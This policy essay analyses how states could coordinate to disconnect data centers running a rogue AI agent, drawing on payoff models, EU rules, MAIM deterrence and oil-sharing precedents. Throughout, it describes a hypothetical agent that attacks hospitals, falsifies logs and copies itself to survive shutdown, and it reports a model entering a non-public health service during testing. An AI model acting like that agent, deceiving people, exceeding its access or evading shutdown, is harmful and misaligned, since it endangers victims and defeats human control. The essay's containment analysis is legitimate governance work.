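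A host state can write such a requirement into its disconnection order, but it has little power over the company beyond its borders. It can threaten to seize the local building, but that threat is weaker once the building is disconnected. The operator's home state can do much more. In June 2026, the United States took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide within hours by sending one letter. The host therefore needs to convince the home state that the system is dangerous, preferably by sharing the evidence that led it to the building.

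This measure leaves the refuge state's gain alone and reduces the harm instead. Suppose one operator runs all the copies of the agent, and its home state orders it to stop them. The country that acted first then gets

100 − 30 = 70

even if the other four governments do nothing and win all its lawful business. If that operator accounts for only half the harm and nobody else takes over its share, the payoff is 20, which is still better than abstaining. Where one surviving copy keeps all the harm alive, stopping half the copies gains nothing, and the payoff falls back to −30.

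A determined customer could move the agent to an operator from a country that hasn't issued an order. Even if the American and Chinese governments acted together, they couldn't close every account, because some operators are neither American nor Chinese. An operator also can't stop a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

The home state may also refuse consent, either because it suspects that the host is using a safety order to help a domestic competitor or because it values the company's revenue more than the host's security. But it has more reason to cooperate than a refuge state does, because the same agent is probably attacking organizations in the home state too, and closing one account costs the company very little.

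The refuge state could respond by ordering the operator to keep the system running. The operator would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Large American companies would usually have more to lose by defying the US government, but their local staff might face fines or arrest. Wingtech's lawsuit in Dongguan shows that companies can face this conflict when they follow one government's order against another country's business.

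### Rules tied to the users' market

A government can also regulate what companies offer to its residents, wherever the servers are. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks and are used in products such as chatbots. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can require a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and accept binding commitments instead, so a restriction could take months. A national authority can sometimes move faster, as Italy's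 did when it blocked ChatGPT within a day.

An operator can't escape such a rule by moving its servers from Frankfurt to Abu Dhabi, because its European customers are still in Europe. A refuge state that took in the displaced work mainly to serve those customers would lose much of the benefit. In the five-state model, the refuge state's gain of 40 falls below 15 once the rule blocks more than 62.5 percent of the displaced business. A market as large as the EU could come close to blocking that share by itself for some services.

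Most of the displaced business is lawful. If a country disconnects a whole building because of one agent, banks and hospitals will move their services abroad along with everyone else. A rule against the dangerous model doesn't affect that business, so the refuge keeps most of its 40. The acting states could instead ban all AI services from the refuge's data centers, but this would cut off their own hospitals again. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because they couldn't tell from a service where its machines were and would have to rely on the companies' records.

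A market rule also leaves the system running. That may be acceptable if the danger comes from the service itself, such as a chatbot that helps its European users commit fraud. Some users would get around the rule with VPNs, but most would probably stop using the chatbot. The rule would do little to stop the agent in the opening case, which can break into European hospitals without having European customers. Even if the Commission ordered the original developer to withdraw its model from the market, the firm's adapted copy would keep running in the refuge state.

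In that case, a market rule helps mainly because the risk of losing access to the EU gives a developer a reason to control who can adapt its models and to keep the ability to switch off licensed copies. The developer would have to do this before the agent escaped, so market rules are more useful for prevention than for an emergency.

### Threats against the refuge state's facilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten each other's AI facilities directly, in a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others by building an AI far more capable than people, its rivals sabotage the project. They begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and may escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers or their power plants. Because each state expects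 this, none makes the attempt.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core threat. States would have to act against a project before it succeeded, so they would need to know how far along it was.

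MAIM targets a rival's bid for dominance, not a country that merely hosts displaced work. An older proposal comes closer to addressing such a refuge state. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a country outside the agreement violated it, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Applied to disconnection, this would mean warning a refuge state that the countries that disconnected their facilities will attack the datacenter if it lets the agent restart there.

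If the refuge believes the threat, the threat works before any computing has moved. In the five-state model with proportional harm, the last state joins if it expects to lose more than 25 by staying out. A one-in-ten chance of an attack that would cause it a loss of more than 250 would be enough.

The attackers would first have to find the right building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Satellites can see the campus that a large training run needs, but an agent on one eight-chip server draws only about ten kilowatts, and intelligence agencies could easily pick the wrong site or miss a second copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building large AI data centers in remote areas and coordinating so that attackers spare those that only run consumer services.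 Neither precaution helps much in this case, because the agent shares its building with other customers.

Even an attack that hit the right building might not stop the work. After Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, most affected customers resumed work in other regions. The agent's owner could do the same, and the attackers would then have to choose between threatening the next refuge state and giving up.

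Governments could also misjudge each other's intentions. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM slows AI development without escalation only if the main decision-makers already share the basic beliefs behind it, and there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word." A refuge state that doubted the agent was dangerous would see an attack on its data center as aggression and might attack in return. If either side had nuclear weapons, the dispute could become far more dangerous than the agent. The paper adds that an AI race without deterrence also raises the risk of escalation. That is a reason to consider using MAIM to deter a race for dominance, but it hardly justifies threatening a country over one agent.

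The same difference weakens the moral defense of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive." AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state that seeks total dominance is the real aggressor, so the threat is self-defense. A country that keeps its data centers connected for the rental income isn't seeking dominance. Its neighbors could still claim self-defense if it knowingly sheltered an agent attacking their hospitals, but they would first have to show that it knew and had refused to act.

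In the five-state model, threats are also least believable where they would be most useful. With proportional harm, a single refuge leaves each of the other four states with a harm of 25, and the refuge could reasonably doubt that they would start a conflict over that. The threat is easier to believe if a single refuge preserves the full harm of 100, but in that case the last state would prefer to join even without a threat.

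## Agreements that make it safer to go first

Trade measures and threats put pressure on the last state to decide, but the first state has a different problem. Its losses begin the day it orders the disconnection, and it can't be sure that anyone will follow. An agreement signed before any emergency can shorten the time it spends alone or help cover its losses during that time.

### A trigger agreed in advance

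Governments that look at the same evidence may disagree about whether it justifies a disconnection. A trigger is a condition that commits every member of an agreement to act once someone has established that it is met. With a trigger, the first government to act doesn't have to persuade the others during a crisis, and its ministers can tell voters that the agreement required the disconnection.

Governments have not agreed on such a condition for rogue AI. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Their first recommendation is that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control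 and on criteria for detecting it.

A trigger can be based on damage or conduct, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses both. Damage is easier to prove, but a trigger based on it applies late. In the opening case, the victims may need months to add up payments that the agent disguised as consulting fees. A trigger based on conduct could apply as soon as investigators find the false logs, but governments could argue over whether the agent deceived the firm or the firm is lying to them.

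An agreed trigger can also go off by mistake. In the five-state model, if all five states order a harmless system shut down, each loses 10 and achieves nothing, just as when five orders miss a hidden copy. The same formula applies, with *q* now the chance that the danger is real and that the orders end it. If investigators are 80 percent sure of each, *q* is 0.64. That is still above the 0.5 at which the last state stops joining, but each government has to be about 91 percent confident in each of the others, up from 78. After one false alarm, governments would probably trust the next alarm less and need even more confidence in each other.

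Mistakes do less harm when an agreement's obligations increase in steps. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin describe a scheme from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones before release. Developers can publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red ones for review. A disconnection agreement could have similar steps. A first alert might require members to isolate the suspected machines from the network for two days, and only a confirmed alert would require them to close a building.

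### Notifying the other hosts

Early warning shortens the time that the first state acts alone. If that state sends its evidence to the other host states a few hours before it orders the disconnection, they may be able to act the same day. They are also less likely to mistake the agent's attacks, or a sudden shutdown in a neighboring country, for a hostile act by another state.

But a warning can leak. The agent in the opening case has broken into a few hundred organizations and might be reading the mail of one that knows about the plan. The recipient might also misuse the warning, for example by blocking traffic from the country that sent it, as other countries blocked flights from South Africa. The first state can reduce both risks by telling each neighbor only about the building on that neighbor's territory. The agreement could then require the neighbor to isolate the machines there within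 a set number of hours.

Governments also can't share information that companies haven't given them. According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The federal agency that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad authority over its companies but spreads oversight across several bodies, some of which lack the technical skill to use that authority.

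Six American companies agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. But the accord itself doesn't require companies to report to regulators, as Lee and Hedlin point out, so an auditor could learn about a rogue agent well before any government did.

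### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a notification channel but have published few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security.

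Five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which use almost the same words, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it.

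*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. This was still unclear more than seven weeks later, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

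The channel also leaves out other affected countries. Bessent described it as a way for the United States and China to tell each other about serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Even if the United States had used the channel for this incident, the warning would have gone to China rather than to Australia, which needed it.

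Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns who makes military decisions, so it would not help a host state that wants to disconnect a civilian facility.

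It is unclear how much further Trump would go. After the meeting he said both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation." The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

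### Orders that take effect together

A government that has been warned can still do nothing. Conditional commitments address this by letting each government sign an order that takes effect only when all the others have signed theirs. This applies the approach of the Montreal Protocol's minimum-participation clause to a single emergency.

In the assurance game, a state doesn't need to be confident that the others will join if the agreement takes effect only when all five sign. A state that signs gets 90 if the other four also sign and loses nothing if they don't, because its own facilities keep running. If it refuses, it gets 0, because no other state's order takes effect and there is no displaced business to win. Signing is therefore better if there is any chance that the others will sign.

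The same clause may fail in the prisoner's dilemma, in which harm is proportional to the work still running, because the signatories have a reason to drop it. If they keep to it, a state that refuses again gets 0 and a state that signs can get 90. But if four have signed and the fifth refuses, the four can drop the condition and act anyway. They would remove 75 of the harm and give up 30 each, so each would gain 45. The fifth can foresee this and wait for them to give in. Where a single refuge is enough for all the harm to continue, the four would give up 30 each and achieve nothing by acting without the fifth, so their refusal to do so is believable.

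Conditional orders also give every member a veto, and the agent keeps running while the last government decides. If the harm of 100 builds up evenly over 20 weeks, each week of waiting adds 5 to the harm each state suffers. It would help to set a deadline after which the states that have signed decide whether to go ahead without the rest. The orders should also take effect at the same time, because an agent that loses one building first could copy itself from the other two before they are disconnected.

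### How the International Energy Agency shares oil

A state may be more willing to act before others are ready if it knows that they will share its losses. Oil importers built a system of this kind after the 1973 crisis, when Arab producers cut their output and placed an embargo on the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. During the embargo, Britain and France were reluctant to share oil openly with the Dutch because they feared losing their own supplies.

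In 1974, importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members must hold emergency stocks, originally 60 days of net imports and now 90, and keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. The founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, requires a joint response if members together lose at least 7 percent of their normal supply. Each member then cuts consumption by 7 percent and draws on its stocks, and countries with more than their share of the remaining oil send some to those with less. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent.

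A second trigger protects a single country that loses more than 7 percent of its supply while the group as a whole does not. The country absorbs the first 7 percent, and the other members cover the rest. A country that normally uses 2 million barrels a day and loses 500,000 would go without 140,000 of them and could claim the other 360,000. The country pays roughly the market price for the oil it receives.

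The treaty also makes it hard to block help by disputing the facts, because the agency's staff determine whether the loss has reached the threshold. If it has, the measures start automatically unless a special majority of members votes to stop them. A reluctant government therefore needs allies to prevent action, whereas under most treaties it could withhold its consent.

In the agency's first five decades, members never activated this allocation system. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the group's shortage stayed below 7 percent, but the price of oil more than doubled. The trigger depended on the size of the shortage, but most of the damage came from the higher price. Sweden asked for help under the one-country rule, and the agency handled the problem informally.

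Members have instead released stocks together, which they can do without reaching the 7 percent threshold. They did so in 1991, 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022, when they agreed to release about 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine. These releases may be a poor guide to how the rules work in a severe disruption, since the IEA has called the disruption from the 2026 war with Iran the largest in the history of the oil market, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. But they do suggest that reserves can be useful even if the formal trigger is badly designed, because governments can agree to use them without it.

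### Sharing the cost of a disconnection

The one-country rule would also work well for a disconnection. In the five-state model, a state that acts alone loses 30. If it bore the first 10 itself and a common fund paid the other 20, it would need much less confidence that its neighbors would act too. The table assumes that one refuge is enough for all the harm to continue, and that the five governments decide simultaneously, without conditional orders.

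| Measure | Chance needed for all four others together | Chance needed for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 78% |
| Refuge state's gain removed | 25% | 71% |
| Compensation of 20 | 16.7% | 64% |
| Both | 10% | 56% |

Compensation helps more than removing the gain from displaced business does, because it protects a state in the outcome it fears most. With three hosts, as in the opening case, the confidence a state needs in each of the others falls from 61 percent to 41 percent with compensation, and to 32 percent with both measures.

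With proportional harm, compensation changes which states act. Once one state has issued an order, each further order up to the fourth reduces harm by 25. Because an order costs 30, no state wants to follow without compensation, but any compensation above 5 makes following worthwhile. The fifth state stays out unless the others also remove its gain from displaced business. If they do, the first state can expect the whole group to follow.

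These figures treat the fund's money as already spent, which is right if members pay in before an emergency. A government can't get its contribution back by abstaining, so the contribution doesn't affect its choice. The most the fund would have to pay is 80, if four states acted without the fifth, which comes to 16 for each of the five members. If the guarantee persuades all five to act, the fund pays out nothing.

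The size of a real fund would depend on whose losses it covered. By the Carnegie figures, a disconnection costs the utility at most about a twentieth of what the operator may lose in revenue. A fund that compensated only the host state's utilities, local governments and treasury would therefore be far cheaper than one that also covered the operator. But covering part of the operator's loss might keep it from suing or complaining to its home government.

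Insurance also makes people less careful. A government that would otherwise act alone only if it could end local harm of 30 might now act to end harm of 10, and sometimes in response to a false alarm. It could also close a foreign company's building for commercial reasons and make its neighbors cover the loss. Requiring the acting state to bear the first part of the loss limits this temptation, and so would a rule that the fund pays only after a confirmed trigger.

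### Reserved computing for hospitals

Governments can't store unused chip time, so the closest thing to an oil stock is a right to interrupt other work. Operators would agree in advance to suspend their own experiments, or customers' less urgent jobs, when another member's hospitals and emergency services need the machines. As with IEA oil, the hospitals could pay the market price.

Each host would need to reserve little capacity. In the five-state model, each host has a fifth of world capacity and uses 80 percent of it. If essential services make up 5 percent of each host's AI work, the other four could take over one host's essential services by each reserving 1 percent of their own capacity. At 80 percent utilization they have that room anyway, but during a chip shortage only a reservation would guarantee it.

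Governments have begun to make agreements that could make it safer to disconnect first. In February 2025, according to Just Security, France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework that covers a one-gigawatt AI data center in France for the Emirates and "virtual data embassies" in both countries for sovereign cloud computing. Such an arrangement would also help with residency rules that keep patient data in the country, provided hospitals copied their data before the emergency.

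Reserves abroad fail if all five hosts disconnect all their facilities, because no member then has machines left to lend. Each member would have to keep some facilities at home running, after investigators had checked that the agent was not in them.

### A pledge not to retaliate

It is easier to compensate a country for lost electricity sales than for a tariff on its cars. Members could promise not to retaliate with tariffs, export bans or limits on chips and model updates when a country orders a disconnection after the agreed trigger. They could also declare that such an order counts as a public-safety measure under their investment treaties, which would give the host country a stronger defense against claims like Wingtech's.

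The most important country to sign is the operator's home state, which for much of the world's computing is the United States. The home state would probably want something in return, such as a right to inspect the evidence or to have the operator remove the agent before the host country closes a building. These conditions would also protect lawful customers, but each would take time.

A home state can break the pledge without admitting it by raising a tariff and citing some other dispute. The United States and China kept chip export controls out of the talks on their alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centers abroad. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead. The two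 governments can evidently talk about AI incidents while they fight over chips, though neither has promised to keep the two issues separate.

### Checking that the others have complied

Each government will want proof that the others have disconnected, because one of them could announce an order and leave the machines running for the rental income. Satellites make a large campus fairly easy to check. For ordinary buildings like those in the opening case, each government could send technicians to the other two countries to seal the isolated machines.

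It is much harder to show that the agent isn't running somewhere else. The most thorough proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. Members would find existing AI chips through sales records, power data, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

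That limit suits large training runs but could miss the agent. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

The agreement leaves groups of 16 chips unmonitored, and that many chips can run a trillion-parameter model, so an AI agent's owner could run the agent on them. A lower limit would cover these groups but would also subject many more small businesses and universities to inspection.

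Such a regime takes years to set up, so governments would need to have it in place before an emergency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. It assumes that the cheaters are well-resourced states and concludes that several imperfect methods can still work well together. A disconnection agreement could accept weaker checks if the harm grows in proportion to the number of machines left running, because a few hidden machines would do little damage. But the checks would have to catch almost every hidden machine if the threat is an agent that needs only one server.

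Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification may leak sensitive information. A government might therefore refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a building that also serves its military, and it could then look like it was cheating even if it had disconnected the machines.

### What existing proposals would cover

None of the leading proposals combines all these parts, mostly because their designers had other problems in mind.

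Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Existing models could keep running, so a licensed agent that had begun to attack hospitals would not violate the training limits. They say that controls on running models would be more invasive, and they want a halt before anyone trains a system that needs such controls.

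An earlier research agenda from the same institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, comes closer to proposing an emergency power. It calls for an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. But its roughly 400 open research questions include what the emergency response plan should be and how international a halt has to be.

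Just Security proposes that middle powers, countries that depend on American or Chinese AI and can't build everything themselves, sign agreements with trusted partners to guarantee each other access to computing and reduce the risk of a cutoff. The model is the International Energy Agency (IEA). The article addresses the threat of a foreign power withholding AI, not an AI agent that nobody controls, but a state that has disconnected its own facilities needs much the same help as one that somebody else has cut off.

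| Proposal | Who has to join | What happens to non-members | Does it cover an emergency disconnection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Chip export controls, then sanctions, and disruption of their projects if necessary | No, it limits training and research |
| Just Security | Like-minded states with something to offer each other | They get no guaranteed access | Not directly, but it could protect a state that disconnects |
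| Somani and colleagues | Governments and developers, without a treaty | Nothing | It covers detection, escalation and containment, but creates no duty to act |
| US–China channel | The United States and China | They receive no alerts | Notification only |

The recommendations by Somani and colleagues are the least ambitious and the easiest to adopt, because a government can start on most of them alone. They include mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and regular exercises. The middle-power agreements would add a way to share costs, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would add inspections. Someone would still have to write the central clause, setting out when members must disconnect a running system and what they owe the first member to do so.

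### Whether a few pivotal hosts would be enough

An agreement between fewer countries is easier to reach. If two hosts controlled all the relevant computing, each would need to be only 38 percent confident in the other, or 17 percent with compensation. With five hosts, each would need to be 78 percent confident in each of the others, or 64 percent with compensation. Whether a small agreement is enough depends on how much work the countries outside it could take over.

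For harm that grows with the amount of computing, action by a few large host countries would achieve most of the possible reduction. The United States has a possible legal claim over about 76 percent of capacity, at home and abroad. If it could enforce that claim everywhere, and facilities had been running at 80 percent utilization, the remaining 24 percent of capacity could run at most 30 percent of the original work. If partners raised the group's reach to 90 percent of capacity, about an eighth of the work could continue.

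The advantage wouldn't last, because those outside the agreement could build their own AI facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect that a coalition led by both countries could bring in almost everyone else during that time by offering benefits to members and imposing sanctions where necessary.

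A few pivotal hosts can't stop an agent that needs only one server, since any country outside the group may have room for it, but they can make it harder for the agent's owner to rent that server. The American rule of November 16 covers remote access as well as shipments, so it applies to customers who rent chips in another country. A similar rule that named the agent's owner could bar that firm from renting American chips in a country outside the group, if the operator there checked who its customers were.

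The three governments in the opening case may not include a pivotal host. They could still agree on a trigger, warn each other and sign conditional orders without anyone else's consent. But they would need the operator's home state to close the agent's accounts elsewhere and to promise not to retaliate. For a small host, an agreement with that state may be more useful than a treaty with twenty others that have little computing capacity.
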